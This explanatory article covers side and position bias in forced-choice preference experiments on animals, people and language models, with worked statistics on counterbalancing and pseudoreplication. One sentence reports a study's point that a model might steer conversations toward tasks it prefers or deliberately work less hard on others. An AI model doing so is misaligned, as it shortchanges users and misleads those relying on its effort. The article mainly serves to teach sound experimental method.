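# Position and side bias in choice experiments, and what observed choices show about preferences

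## What does a forced-choice test measure?

In a forced-choice test, the subject must pick one of the options offered. The subject may be a rat, a person or a language model (an AI system trained to predict and produce text). Gustav Fechner developed the method in the nineteenth century in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that studies how well observers detect physical stimuli. In a typical psychophysics version, the observer must say whether a dim light appeared in the top or bottom half of a display, even if they don't know. Unlike that question, a preference test has no right answer. The experimenter offers two drinks, two cages or two sentences and takes the pick as a sign of which one the subject likes better.

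Every option in a forced-choice test has a position. On a table, one cup is on the left and the other on the right, and in a list, one line comes before the other. Animals, people and language models all sometimes lean towards one position, so a choice can result from the option, its position, or both. Researchers call this problem side bias, position bias or order effects, among other names.

### From "it chose x" to "it prefers x"

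In a T-maze, a mouse goes down a corridor that splits into a left and a right branch, with a different item at the end of each. Experimenters usually count an item as preferred if the animal entered its branch first or spent more time there, according to Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*. If almond milk is on the left and the mouse turns left, the experimenter observes a left turn and infers from it that the mouse prefers almond milk.

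In *Implicit and Explicit Consumer Perceptions of Cashews*, 80 consumers each had to choose between two shops' own-label cashews, and 52 of them (65%) chose the same brand. The researchers concluded that consumers clearly preferred that brand, because such an uneven split would be unlikely if each choice were random. But this test cannot by itself distinguish a preference for the nuts from a habit of choosing, say, the second sample. The 65% is also a share of people, so it could mean that most shoppers would pick that brand every time, or that each shopper would pick it about two times in three.

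In a forced-choice test of a language model, the experimenter writes out the options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two outcomes, labelled "Option A" and "Option B", asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told the model to reply with one letter only. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) used the same format for investment choices. Option A was a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and option B was a portfolio with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. A model that answers "B" seems to accept more risk for more return, but the test records only the letter.

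A single choice may be an accident, so evidence of a preference has to come from repeated choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses "revealed preference" for a disposition to choose one thing over another, which leaves open whether the chooser feels anything. A stated preference is what the subject reports when asked. Mazeika's team count one-letter answers as stated preferences because the model never receives the option it picks. Repeated choices alone don't establish an item preference, which is a tendency to choose an option for what it is, whatever its position. They could also come from a habit, such as always turning left.

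A position effect is any change in an option's chance of being chosen that is caused by where or when it appears. Side bias is a left-right position effect, a subject's tendency to choose one side regardless of what the experimenter places there. Position effects in a sequence or list are usually called order effects.

The clearest way to see a side bias is to offer two identical options. *Light wavelength and pulsing frequency affect avoidance responses of Canada geese* did this before testing how the birds react to coloured lights, putting 23 geese in the arena three times each with the lights off on both sides. The estimate works out at about a 41% chance of going right, which did not differ significantly from an even split, although with so few trials the data were also compatible with a true figure near 30%. Buchanan and Foster ran the equivalent check on language models, which they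 called reflexivity. If two labels stand for the same option, the model should choose each label equally often. Reflexivity was one of the two weakest of their six tests of rational choice.

A subject is indifferent when it values two options equally, but an even split in its choices is at best evidence of indifference. The experimenter also has to decide how uneven a split must be before it counts as a preference. Pfefferle and colleagues analysed their animals' drinking data under two rules. One counted any departure from 50:50 as a preference, and the other treated any split between 35:65 and 65:35 as a tie. More animals count as indifferent under the second rule, even though the data are the same.

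A confound is a second factor that varies together with the one under study, so their effects can't be separated in the data. If almond milk is always on the left, side is confounded with drink. Side can also be confounded with order. In the milkshake tests of *Age group determines the acceptability of protein derived off-flavour*, participants tasted each pair from left to right, so the left cup was also the first cup, and a tendency to choose it could come from either its side or its order. The researchers did randomise which sample came first. In a prompt, the first option is usually also labelled A, so order is confounded with label.

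*PerSo* (2026) tests how well language models judge attempts at persuasion. It shuffled the order of the two persuaders for the models, so the share of first-option answers could serve as a measure of position effects. Twelve of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three favoured the second. The paper notes that the human annotators' shares are confounded because the correct answer came second in most of the items they saw, so an annotator who often chose the second option may have been answering correctly.

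The standard precaution is counterbalancing, which means presenting each option equally often in each position. Pfefferle's team, for instance, gave macaques two bottles at a time, then repeated every pairing with their positions switched.

### Two chances and two rates

A subject chooses between two options, x and y. The chance that it chooses x is a when x is on the left and c when x is on the right. In a list or a prompt, "left" means first and "right" means second. If every subject chooses only once, as at the cashew table, a is the share of people choosing x among those who found it on the left, and c is the share among those who found it on the right.

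Suppose x stands on each side equally often. Its overall choice rate is then the mean of the two chances:

x's choice rate = (a + c)/2

The rate of choosing left takes one more step. When x is on the left, the subject goes left with chance a. When x is on the right, going left means choosing y, which happens with chance 1 − c. So:

rate of choosing left = (a + 1 − c)/2

Three imaginary subjects show what the two rates pick up.

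| Subject | a | c | x's choice rate | Rate of choosing left | x's choice rate if x always stands on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item preference only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Side bias only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The subject with only an item preference follows x from side to side, so it goes left exactly half the time. The subject with only a side bias goes left nine times in ten but gets x half the time, because x is on the left half the time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) notes the same result for language models that choose between texts, where a model that always takes the first text gives either text a score of 0.5. In the last row, the two tendencies reinforce each other when x is on the left and cancel when it is on the right. This subject chooses x more often than y overall, but the trials with x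 on the right give a c of 0.5, which would look like indifference if one saw only those trials.

If x stays on the left throughout, as in the last column, the experimenter observes a but never c. All three subjects choose x 90% of the time, and more such trials would only make that estimate more precise. With a at 0.9, c could be anything from 0 to 1, so x's choice rate in a balanced test could be anything from 0.45 to 0.95. The experimenter therefore can't tell even which option the subject would choose more often in a balanced test.

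We can learn more from the balanced version. If a subject ignores the options and goes left with a fixed chance s, then a = s and c = 1 − s, so x's choice rate is (s + 1 − s)/2, which is one half for any s. So if x's true rate in a balanced test differs from one half, the subject is responding to something about the options. Likewise, if position makes no difference, then a = c and the rate of choosing left is one half. We can also calculate a and c from the two rates, since a is their sum minus one half, and c is x's choice rate minus the rate of choosing left, plus one half.

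Animal researchers often condense the side component into one index. *An operant-based touchscreen morph discrimination task*, a study of rats, defines it as the absolute difference between left and right touches divided by all touches, so 0 means no side bias and 1 means the same side on every trial. In a balanced test, the expected value of this index is the absolute difference between a and c. For the three subjects in the table, it would be 0, 0.8 and 0.4.

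Real subjects can be more extreme than the imaginary ones. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave a value dilemma to each of two Anthropic language models, 20 times with each assignment of the letters A and B to the options. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times. Each option therefore had a = 0 and c = 1, which gives a choice rate of 0.5, and the rate of choosing A was zero. Claude Fable 5 chose the same option in 93% of its answers, changing its letter when the labels were swapped. With an average that high, neither a nor c can be below 0.86 for that option, so position could have had little effect.

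### Uses and assumptions

People run these tests to act on the results. In animal welfare, one example comes from the NC3Rs, a British centre for reducing and improving the use of animals in research. Its guidance *Evaluating enrichment approach 2* describes two linked cages that differ only in lighting, at 100 and 250 lux. The time an animal spends in each cage is meant to indicate which light suits it better. The animal may go back and forth, so this is a looser kind of choice than a single forced pick. Food companies want to know which recipe will sell, and *Trends and Directions of Preference Elicitation and Assessment in Food Science* describes the pairwise comparison of products as a forced-choice test between two alternatives.

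Researchers study the preferences of AI systems partly for practical reasons. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may steer conversations towards tasks it prefers or work less hard on others, and that its preferences may clash with those of its users. Another reason is concern for the models' own welfare. The LessWrong post *Do LLMs have stable preferences* describes how Anthropic's welfare team gave Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks and found that its strongest preference was against harmful ones. Anthropic's later welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on task preferences.

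All of these uses require not only a control for position but also a subject that has noticed both options and understood what they were. Pfefferle's team gave their mice 24 hours with each liquid before the tests began, while their macaques first encountered quinine and salt water during the test. The milkshake drinkers were told to taste both cups before answering. When a language model has to reply with a single letter, there is no comparable step to observe. Buchanan and Foster liken such replies to fast, associative judgement in people rather than deliberation.

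The subject must also be answering the question the experimenter has in mind. Pfefferle and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice chose between almond milk and apple juice in a T-maze. Earlier tests had indicated a strong preference for almond milk, but in the maze the mice went to both branches about equally often and hardly drank anything. The experimenters concluded that the maze was unsuitable for the test. The mice were probably exploring. Language models can also fail to answer the intended question. A model can reply with something other than A or B, which is why Buchanan and Foster measure how likely it is to choose one of the options offered. It can also treat the choice as hypothetical. Wang's team tried to prevent this by making each model start on the task it had picked.

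Welfare researchers also assume that animals choose in their own best interests. The NC3Rs state this assumption explicitly and add several cautions. An animal can choose only among the options it gets, its choice may hold only for that time of day or stage of life, and a simple preference test does not measure how much the preferred option matters to it. A preference also does not show that the chooser likes the option. *Consumer Perceptions and Acceptability of Traditional Dishes Prepared with Provitamin A-Biofortified Maize* notes that a taster may dislike both samples and still prefer one, so the researchers also asked for ratings.

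Forced choices can agree closely with ratings. Pfefferle's team showed 25 people all 21 pairings of seven pictures, from a lake to a scene of war, with left and right randomised, and asked which picture evoked more positive feelings. The scale built from their choices had a rank correlation of 0.96 with ratings that about 100 other people had given the same pictures. For seven pictures that were closer together in appeal, the correlation was 0.86, though both figures are based on only seven points.

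The mice chose less consistently when the options were similar. When the liquids differed strongly, no mouse chose in circles (A over B, B over C, but C over A). With water and four weak solutions, about 32% of the possible triples were circular, and the mice as a group ranked a weaker sugar solution above a sweeter one.

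## How can a side bias look like a preference?

If option x is always on the left, a habit of choosing the left option can be mistaken for a preference for x. The mistake is harder to spot when subjects give sensible reasons for their choices, or when a large number of choices makes the result look reliable.

### Identical stockings

In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by, who thought they were taking a consumer survey, which pair was the best quality. Nisbett and Wilson reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one.

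Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people's judgements through the smell of the garments. In a second survey, 378 people judged four nightgowns that did differ, and again chose the right-most disproportionately often. They describe the effect as "quite large" only for the stockings.

Their article gives the ratio between the two ends but not the share at each of the four positions. If position had made no difference, about 13 people would have chosen each pair. The ratio was almost four to one, so nearly 80% of the people who chose an end pair chose the one on the right. That is a larger share than the 65% that led the cashew researchers to report a clear brand preference. If a manufacturer had sewn a different label into each pair and kept the pairs in the same positions all day, the label on the right would have easily beaten the label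 on the left. The experimenters could recognize that result as an error because they knew the stockings were identical, but nobody knows that about the products in an ordinary test.

The interviewers also asked people why they had chosen as they did. Nobody mentioned position, and people instead mentioned things like the quality of the stockings, according to Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. So asking subjects for their reasons is a poor check on side bias, since they may talk about the item even when its position determined their choice.

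Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this and similar studies that people often can't report what causes their choices. Newell and Shanks disagree, arguing that position almost certainly did not affect the choice directly. Wilson and Nisbett had confirmed in a 1978 article that people examined the stockings from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the new pair as long as it is no worse. If the pairs are identical, she will choose the last one, and she can truthfully say that she was judging quality. Newell and Shanks, who credit the argument to Smith and Miller (1978), compare her to someone who views one apartment a day from Monday to Thursday and picks Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced her. The interviewers didn't ask people whether they were comparing the pairs in sequence, which they would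 have had to do to show an unconscious influence.

This may well be right about what the shoppers knew, but it doesn't mean their choices show a preference for a particular pair. Under the rule that Newell and Shanks propose, shoppers choose whichever pair comes last, so they would choose a different pair if that one were moved to the other end. The rule also can't be the whole explanation. If everyone had looked from left to right and followed it exactly, nobody would have chosen the left-most pair, but some people did.

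Another objection is that the test was unfair to the shoppers. In a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's article, a critic points out that identical goods give people no good reason to prefer one, so any reason they give is bound to be wrong. The critic likens this to testing human colour vision in dim light. People may know their reasons much better when the goods really differ. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection is only meant to reveal the process. All of these objections concern self-knowledge, and none is about whether the right-most pair did best. But they are about the original data, and 52 people are too few to measure the size of the effect with any precision.

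### Learning to like a place

In a place-conditioning experiment, an animal learns to associate one compartment of a box with a drug, an injury or relief from pain. The box's two main compartments have different walls or floors. To test a drug, the experimenter first lets the animal roam freely and records how long it spends in each compartment. Over the next few days, the experimenter shuts the animal in one compartment after giving it the drug and in the other after giving it an inactive liquid, usually saline. The animal then roams freely again without the drug. If it now spends more time in the drug compartment, researchers call this a conditioned place preference. If it spends less, they call it a conditioned place aversion.

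The experimenter wants to measure only the place preference that the treatment created, but any preference the animal already had enters the same measurement. Researchers therefore ask whether the apparatus and the assignment are unbiased. An apparatus is unbiased if the animals, on average, spend equal time in both compartments before training. An assignment is unbiased if the experimenter decides at random, or nearly so, which compartment each animal will associate with the treatment. *Flood-conditioned place aversion as a novel non-pharmacological aversive learning procedure in mice* uses both definitions. The researchers let each mouse explore for 30 minutes and excluded any that spent more than 70% of the time on one side.

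An apparatus can be unbiased on average even when every animal prefers one side. If half the mice spend 65% of their time on the left and the other half spend 65% on the right, the group average is even and no mouse exceeds the 70% limit. The result then depends heavily on which side is paired with the drug for each mouse. In *G protein‐biased kratom‐alkaloids and synthetic carfentanil‐amide opioids as potential treatments*, a study of possible drugs for alcohol use disorder, the researchers gave half the mice the drug on the side they already preferred and the other half on the side they didn't.

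Other laboratories use biased assignment on purpose. In *Effects of imidazoline agents in a rat conditioned place preference model*, rats had one 15-minute session in a box with a black and a white compartment. They then received drugs in the compartment they had liked less on four days, and saline in the other on the four days in between. Rats in *Effect of risperidone on morphine‐induced conditioned place preference* also received the drug in the compartment that interested them less. With this method, spending more time in the drug compartment than before does not necessarily mean that the animal has come to like it.

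Suppose every rat spends 30% of its time in the white compartment before training, and the drug raises this to 45%. The drug may have made the white compartment attractive, or it may have calmed rats that had been avoiding the compartment because they were afraid of its white walls. The table gives invented figures for the percentage of time that rats spend in the drug compartment after training.

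| What the drug does | Drug given in white (disliked) | Drug given in black (liked) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Makes its compartment attractive | 45 | 85 | 65 |
| Only removes a dislike | 50 | 70 | 60 |

With biased assignment, the experimenter sees only the white column, where an attractive drug and a calming one both produce a rise. Giving half the rats the drug in black can distinguish the two, because a drug that only removes a dislike has nothing to remove there. But the experimenter has to look at the two groups separately, because the calming drug's mean is also above 50%. Averaging the groups can therefore make reduced aversion look like liking, even with unbiased assignment. If the compartments are otherwise equal, losing a dislike could bring a rat up to about 50% in white, so if a rat ends at 70%, the drug has probably done more than remove a dislike.

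Part of a rise may involve no change in the rat. The experimenter identifies the less visited compartment from one short session, and some rats will have visited it less by chance. A rat with no lasting preference might spend 40% of that session in white. At the final test it will spend 50% there on average, so a drug that did nothing will appear to have produced a gain of ten percentage points. This is called regression to the mean. Experimenters can measure it, along with any effect of getting used to the box, by giving another group saline in both compartments. Comparing the groups can't show whether the drug is pleasant or calming, because only treated rats feel either effect.

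How much this matters depends on the size of the initial preference. *Methamphetamine-induced conditioned place preference in LG/J and SM/J mouse strains* describes an experiment in which mice always received the drug on the left, where their initial preference was about 2–6% lower. The researchers deliberately didn't counterbalance the sides, so that the drug's effects and the mice's genes would not interact with different surroundings. Because the initial gap was small, a fading dislike of the left could explain only a small rise in preference for it. But a general drift to the left during the experiment would also make the drug seem more appealing, and no mouse received the drug on the right, which would have revealed the drift.

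Researchers test for aversion by reversing the procedure and pairing the treatment with the chamber the animal prefers. In *Effects of Biased Analogues of the Kappa Opioid Receptor Agonist, U50,488*, mice spent each morning in their less preferred chamber after an inactive injection and each afternoon in their preferred chamber after a drug. If a mouse later avoids the chamber it first preferred, the cause could be the drug, a fading of the original preference, or the time of day. Some mice instead received the inactive injection in both sessions, which gives a baseline for comparison.

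Arrazola and Torrey (2019), in *Conditioned place avoidance using encapsulated calcium propionate as an appetite suppressant*, used this method to test whether the suppressant makes young hens of a breed that farmers keep on restricted feed feel unwell. They first gave 24 birds four trials each in a T-maze with a red and a blue compartment. Twelve birds preferred red, one preferred blue and three favoured a side. With two exceptions, each bird then received the suppressant in its preferred colour and a dummy pill in the other. The experimenters used two mirror-image mazes, one with red on the left and the other with red on the right, so that they could not mistake a habit of turning left for a preference for red.

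The birds chose the dummy-pill colour more often after a first round of training and more often again after a second. Arrazola and Torrey note that the starting level was below 50% by design, so chance could have contributed to the first rise. A bird choosing at random has a 10 in 16 chance of picking the same colour on at least three of the four trials, which was enough to count as a preference. But chance would have produced about as many birds preferring blue as red, and 12 preferred red while one preferred blue, so much of the liking for red was probably real. The second rise is also hard to explain by regression to the mean, which should have been complete by the first retest. However, every bird received the suppressant, so there is no untreated group to show whether the birds would have lost interest in red anyway.

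### What the octopuses avoided

In a 2021 study, the biologist Robyn Crook used octopuses' initial chamber preferences to test for pain. According to the pain researchers' association IASP, each octopus first explored a three-chambered box for 15 minutes while Crook noted which chamber it preferred. Crook then injected it with acetic acid or saline and confined it to its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. In the last session, it could move freely again. The eight octopuses given acid now avoided the chamber they had originally preferred, while the seven given saline showed no significant change.

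In a second experiment, Crook injected octopuses with acid or saline and confined each to the chamber it preferred. She later injected all of them with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and confined them to the other end chamber. The acid-treated animals came to prefer the lidocaine chamber, but the saline-treated animals did not. Crook concluded that the acid causes lasting pain, that octopuses find this pain unpleasant, and that they value relief from it.

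A fixed side bias can't explain the first result, because it would have kept the animals in the chamber they already favoured. Regression to the mean or 20 minutes of confinement could have drawn them away from it, but either should have affected the saline animals too, since they went through the same selection and confinement. The needle prick is also an unlikely cause, because Crook gave the injections under light sedation, outside the box, and waited until the animals had recovered. In the second experiment, if lidocaine were pleasant in itself, the saline-treated animals should also have come to prefer the chamber paired with it.

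Every octopus in the second experiment received lidocaine. The acid-injected animals had spent time with untreated acid in one end chamber and with lidocaine in the other. If they merely avoided the first chamber, they would have ended up more often in the second, even if relief had done nothing to make it attractive. A comparison group given acid and then saline would have helped to separate the two explanations. The evidence for avoidance is therefore stronger than the evidence that octopuses sought relief, and with seven or eight animals in a group, neither result is precise.

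Even when avoidance is well controlled, inferring conscious pain from it takes a further step. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, a 2026 review, treats learned preferences of this kind as evidence that one experience has more negative value for the animal than another, and treats conscious feeling as an additional inference. It also describes experiments on calves that show how hard these preferences can be to interpret. After their horn buds were removed under local anaesthetic, calves preferred a pen they associated with the anaesthetic plus the painkiller meloxicam to one they associated with the anaesthetic alone. When the painkiller was ketoprofen, they spent less time in the painkiller pen. Ede and colleagues, who ran the experiments, suggested that the ketoprofen had worn off during the session, so the calves linked the pen with returning pain, but they did not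 test this. In another experiment, calves did not avoid the pen they associated with castration under several forms of pain control, but this doesn't show that the castration was painless.

### Eight animals and eighty choices

Each shopper in the stockings survey chose once, but animals usually choose many times. An experimenter who treats these repeated choices as independent can mistake the animals' habits of choosing one side for a preference that none of them has.

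An experimenter might test eight animals that have no preference between x and y. Each animal always goes to the same side, which is equally likely to be left or right, independently of the others. The experimenter puts x on the left and y on the right, never swaps them, and lets each animal choose ten times. Animals that favour the left therefore always choose x, and the rest always choose y. The experimenter then pools the 80 choices and tests them as if they were 80 tosses of a fair coin.

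The outcome depends only on how many of the eight favour x's side. If four do, x gets 40 of the 80 choices and the experimenter correctly finds no preference. If five do, x gets 50, and the p-value, which is the chance of a split at least this uneven if all 80 choices were fair coin tosses, is about 0.03. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the experimenter reports a preference for x.

| Animals favouring x's side | Chance of this outcome | Choices of x out of 80 | Pooled p-value |
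|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27.3% | 40 | 1 |
| 5 or 3 | 43.8% | 50 or 30 | 0.03 |
| 6 or 2 | 21.9% | 60 or 20 | below 0.00001 |
| 7 or 1 | 6.3% | 70 or 10 | below 0.00001 |
| 8 or 0 | 0.8% | 80 or 0 | below 0.00001 |

Eight animals can divide between two sides in 2⁸ = 256 equally likely ways, and 70 of these put four on each side. The false-positive rate is therefore 1 − 70/256, or about 73%, although the experimenter believes it is at most 5%.

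The test assumes 80 separate pieces of information, but there are only eight. If the choices were independent, the number of choices of x would have a standard deviation of √(80 × ½ × ½), or about 4.5. Here all ten choices in a block are the same, so the standard deviation is 10 × √(8 × ½ × ½), or about 14.1. A result ten choices away from an even split is therefore ordinary here, though it would be unusual if the choices were independent.

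Collecting more choices from the same animals raises the false-positive rate. With one choice each, only a unanimous result is significant, so the rate is 2/256, or 0.8%. It rises to 7% with two choices each, 29% with five and 73% with ten. It rises no further because a split of four against four never becomes significant. An odd number of animals can't split evenly, so with enough choices per animal, every such experiment would produce a significant result. Even if each animal goes to its favoured side only 70% of the time, ten choices each give a false-positive rate of roughly 18%.

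The experimenter can avoid this by giving each animal one score and testing the eight scores. A seven-to-one split then has a p-value of 0.07, and only an eight-to-none split is significant. Similarly, Arrazola and Torrey turned each hen's four choices into one percentage and treated the pen, which housed four birds, as the independent unit in their statistical model.

Counting animals instead of choices doesn't help when the animals share a bias. If x is on the left and a draught sends all eight animals there, the correct test gives a p-value of 0.008 for a preference that doesn't exist. The stocking experiment was a similar case, since every choice came from a different person and the bias was mostly in the same direction.

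Repeated answers from one language model are more like the choices of a single animal. If Won and colleagues had never swapped the letters in their value dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8's 40 answers of "B" would have looked like a consistent preference for the option labeled B.

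## How can a side bias hide a preference?

Swapping the sides keeps an experimenter from mistaking a side bias for a preference for option x, but it can lead to the opposite mistake of missing a real preference. A subject that always goes left will choose x in exactly half of a balanced set of trials, even if it likes x much better than y. Claude Opus 4.8's 40 answers of "B" averaged out in this way. An experimenter who looks only at the average may conclude that the subject doesn't care which option it gets.

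### What an even split leaves open

An indifferent subject that picks at random will choose each option about half the time, but so will some subjects with a clear preference. One may prefer x but care more about going left. Another may alternate between left and right, wherever the options are. Another may not have noticed that the options differ, like a mouse that turns before it can smell either drink. The table shows what to expect from each of these subjects over many trials if x is on the left in a randomly chosen half.

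| Subject | x's choice rate when x is on the left (a) | x's choice rate when x is on the right (c) | x's overall choice rate | Goes to the same side as on the trial before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, picks at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | half the time |
| Likes x, always goes left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | always |
| Likes x, alternates sides | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | never |
| Would like x, hasn't noticed the difference, picks at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | half the time |

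The overall choice rate is the same for all four subjects. To detect the one that always goes left, the experimenter has to look at a and c separately. The alternating subject can be detected only from the order of its turns. The subject that hasn't noticed the difference behaves exactly like the indifferent one, so to tell them apart the experimenter has to change the test, for example by making the subject sample both options first.

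Detecting a side bias doesn't show whether the subject also has a preference. A subject that values x and y equally and habitually goes left also has an a of 1 and a c of 0. More trials of the same kind don't help, because all four subjects in the table have a true rate of one half.

When the experimenter pools a group's choices, an even split may also occur because half the animals consistently choose x and the other half y. The experimenter can detect this by calculating each animal's choice rate separately.

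### How large must a preference be to show?

Suppose that going left is worth three units to a subject and that x is worth one unit more than y. The left option is then worth four units more than the right when x is on the left, and two units more when x is on the right, so the subject always goes left and chooses x half the time. If x is instead worth four units more than y, the right option is worth one unit more whenever x is there, so the subject chooses x every time.

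A side bias completely hides a preference between items as long as the preference is weaker than the bias. Gutierrez Miranda (2021) writes in the thesis *Analysis of Positional Bias Within Multiple Stimulus Without Replacement Preference Assessments* that everyone probably has some position bias, and that it becomes a problem when it controls a person's choices at least as much as their preference for the items does.

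Real subjects are rarely so strict. Suppose instead that the subject chooses the better side 73% of the time when its advantage is one unit, 88% when it is two and 98% when it is four. If x is worth one unit more than y, the subject chooses x 98% of the time when x is on the left and 12% when it is on the right. The average is 55%, which reveals some of the hidden preference.

| How much more x is worth than y | Strict subject, left worth 3 | Variable subject, left worth 3 | Variable subject, no side bias |
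|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 73% |
| 2 | 50% | 63% | 88% |
| 4 | 100% | 87% | 98% |

For the variable subject, a side bias makes a preference look weaker than it is, so a modest experiment can easily miss it. Without a side bias, the experimenter needs roughly 35 choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the one-unit preference at the usual significance threshold. With the side bias, the experimenter needs roughly 200, even when the analysis compares the two positions directly.

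By the same arithmetic, making the options more unequal can overcome the side bias. If the subject then starts choosing the better item on whichever side it appears, the experimenter knows that the subject can notice the difference and that the side matters less to it than that difference. This still doesn't show whether the subject had a preference between the original two options, but it limits how large that preference could have been.

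### Mice that took turns

In the T-maze experiment that Pfefferle and colleagues describe, 13 mice showed no preference between almond milk and apple juice. The researchers then changed how mice got used to the maze, the cues that marked the branches and the timing of the trials. This time, 12 mice chose between millet, which they were known to find rewarding, and plain bedding.

Making the options more unequal was not enough to reveal a preference, even with millet against bedding, which is close to a choice between something and nothing. In both experiments the mice alternated between the branches, and the researchers concluded that the mice were exploring instead of following their preference.

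The same threshold applies if the three extra units go to the branch that the mouse didn't visit last time, instead of always to the left side. The mouse then alternates unless the difference between the items exceeds three units. Other researchers use the T-maze to study alternation, because rodents do it without training, but the habit interferes with preference tests.

A mouse that alternates between left and right can also appear to prefer one option, depending on when the experimenter swaps the options' sides.

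| Where the experimenter puts x | How often the alternating mouse chooses x |
|---|---|
| Always on the left | half the time |
| Left, left, right, right, and so on | half the time |
| Left, right, left, right, and so on | every time |
| Right, left, right, left, and so on | never |

The last two schedules are perfectly counterbalanced, with x on each side equally often. The mouse still seems to have a total preference for one item, because a and c are both 1 or both 0. Looking at the two positions separately wouldn't expose the mistake. The experimenter would have to notice that the mouse's turns are as regular as the schedule, or avoid the coincidence by choosing the items' sides at random.

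The researchers seem right that the T-maze was unsuitable. If a test can't detect a preference for millet over bedding, we can't infer anything about two new foods from an even split between them in the same test. The researchers argued that exploring in this way makes sense for animals that already have plenty to eat. Hungry mice might therefore return to the better food more readily, but the test would then measure the preferences of hungry mice.

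The result doesn't show that every T-maze is unsuitable for testing preferences. The mice were all females of one laboratory strain, and Arrazola and Torrey's hens readily showed a preference for red over blue in a maze of the same shape.

### When a person always chooses the same side

Some autistic people and people with intellectual disabilities have difficulty telling others what they like. Teachers and therapists need to know, because they use favourite foods, toys or activities as rewards when teaching new skills. So they offer two items at a time and count how often the person picks each one.

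Eight items make 28 pairs. If the therapist offers each pair twice, swapping the sides, every item appears 14 times. A person who always takes the item on the left will pick every item exactly seven times. The person may have an obvious favourite, but the scores won't show it, and the therapist won't know what to use as a reward. If the therapist saves time by offering each pair only once, the scores will differ, but only because some items were on the left more often than others.

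Bourret, Iwata and colleagues (2012), in *Elimination of Position-Biased Responding in Individuals with Autism and Intellectual Disabilities*, worked with five people who each typically picked whatever was on one particular side. They repeated the paired test at intervals and, in between, tried to break the habit with training.

In the first kind of training, one of the two items was something the person was known to value less, so always choosing the favoured side now sometimes meant getting that item. This ended the side bias for three of the five people. They could evidently tell the items apart and cared which one they got, so their earlier even scores were not evidence of indifference.

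A difference in quality did not affect the other two people's choices. Bourret's team then changed the amount of the reward so that people got more by choosing without a side bias, but this also failed. A correction procedure, in which the experimenter repeats a trial after an error, finally worked. If the poor item is on the left and the person takes it, the experimenter presents the same arrangement again.

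In these two cases, the side may have mattered more to them than any difference the researchers had tried, or they may not have been weighing the items at all. If someone takes whatever is on the left without looking to the right, a bigger reward on the right can't attract them. The correction procedure might help under either explanation. In an ordinary balanced test, someone who always goes left still gets the better item half the time, so they have fairly little reason to change. When the trial is repeated after each error, the same person keeps getting the poor item until they try the other side.

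Both methods depend on knowing in advance which item is better. A therapist can't correct a choice if the purpose of the test is to find out which item the person prefers. The training therefore has to use a pair in which the better item is known, and the therapist has to hope that the person will keep choosing by item rather than by side when the preference is unknown.

Training doesn't always remove a side bias permanently. In an experiment with four preschoolers who had no disability, researchers produced a side bias by making items on one side take more effort to select. Training with a poorer item removed the bias, but it returned when the training stopped. We would expect this if the children were weighing the effort against the quality of the items. The large difference in quality during training would have outweighed the effort, while the smaller differences in the ordinary test would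 not. A bias that is only a habit, with no extra effort sustaining it, might be easier to remove permanently.

We can't tell how common side bias is from five people who all had a strong one. Gutierrez Miranda looked for position bias in recordings of 19 autistic children, aged two to five, taking a different kind of test. Each child picked items one at a time from a row of eight until none were left, and did this five times. The children varied, but as a group they showed little position bias. *Analysis of four measures of positional bias*, a version of the study published in 2023, reports the same result.

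A row of items is harder to analyse for side bias than a pair. When the number of items is odd, the middle one is neither left nor right, and the chance of picking the left-most item at random falls from 33.3% with three items to 12.5% with eight. Gutierrez Miranda therefore compared four ways of dividing the row into left, centre and right. The finding may not carry over to paired tests, because children who choose fairly evenly across a row might still favour one side when there are only two items.

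### Choosing to feed a partner

Researchers have also used choice tests to study whether animals care about each other. In a prosocial choice test, an animal chooses between two options that give it the same amount of food, but only one also feeds a partner. If the animal picks that option more than half the time, researchers take this as a sign that it prefers the partner to be fed.

If the option that feeds the partner is on each side equally often, an ape that always reaches left will feed its partner in half the trials. An ape with no interest in its partner would do so about as often, so a side bias can easily pass for indifference. This is more likely than in a choice between two foods, because both options give the ape the same food and differ only in whether the partner eats too. If the ape values the partner's meal less than it likes one side, it will keep choosing that side and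 look indifferent.

In *Rats prefer mutual rewards in a prosocial choice task*, Hernandez-Lallement, van Wingerden and colleagues (2015) note that results from non-human primates vary widely. They suggest that differences between individuals, species and experimental designs may all contribute. Undetected side biases could add to this variation.

Their own experiment used 48 rats as choosers and included several precautions against side bias. Two T-mazes faced each other with a transparent, perforated wall between them. The chooser entered its left or right compartment, and ten seconds later the experimenter directed the partner into the compartment opposite. The chooser received three pellets in either compartment. The partner also received three pellets if the chooser had entered one of the compartments, but nothing if it had entered the other. Since the partner always ended up directly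 opposite, the chooser couldn't get closer to it by choosing one side.

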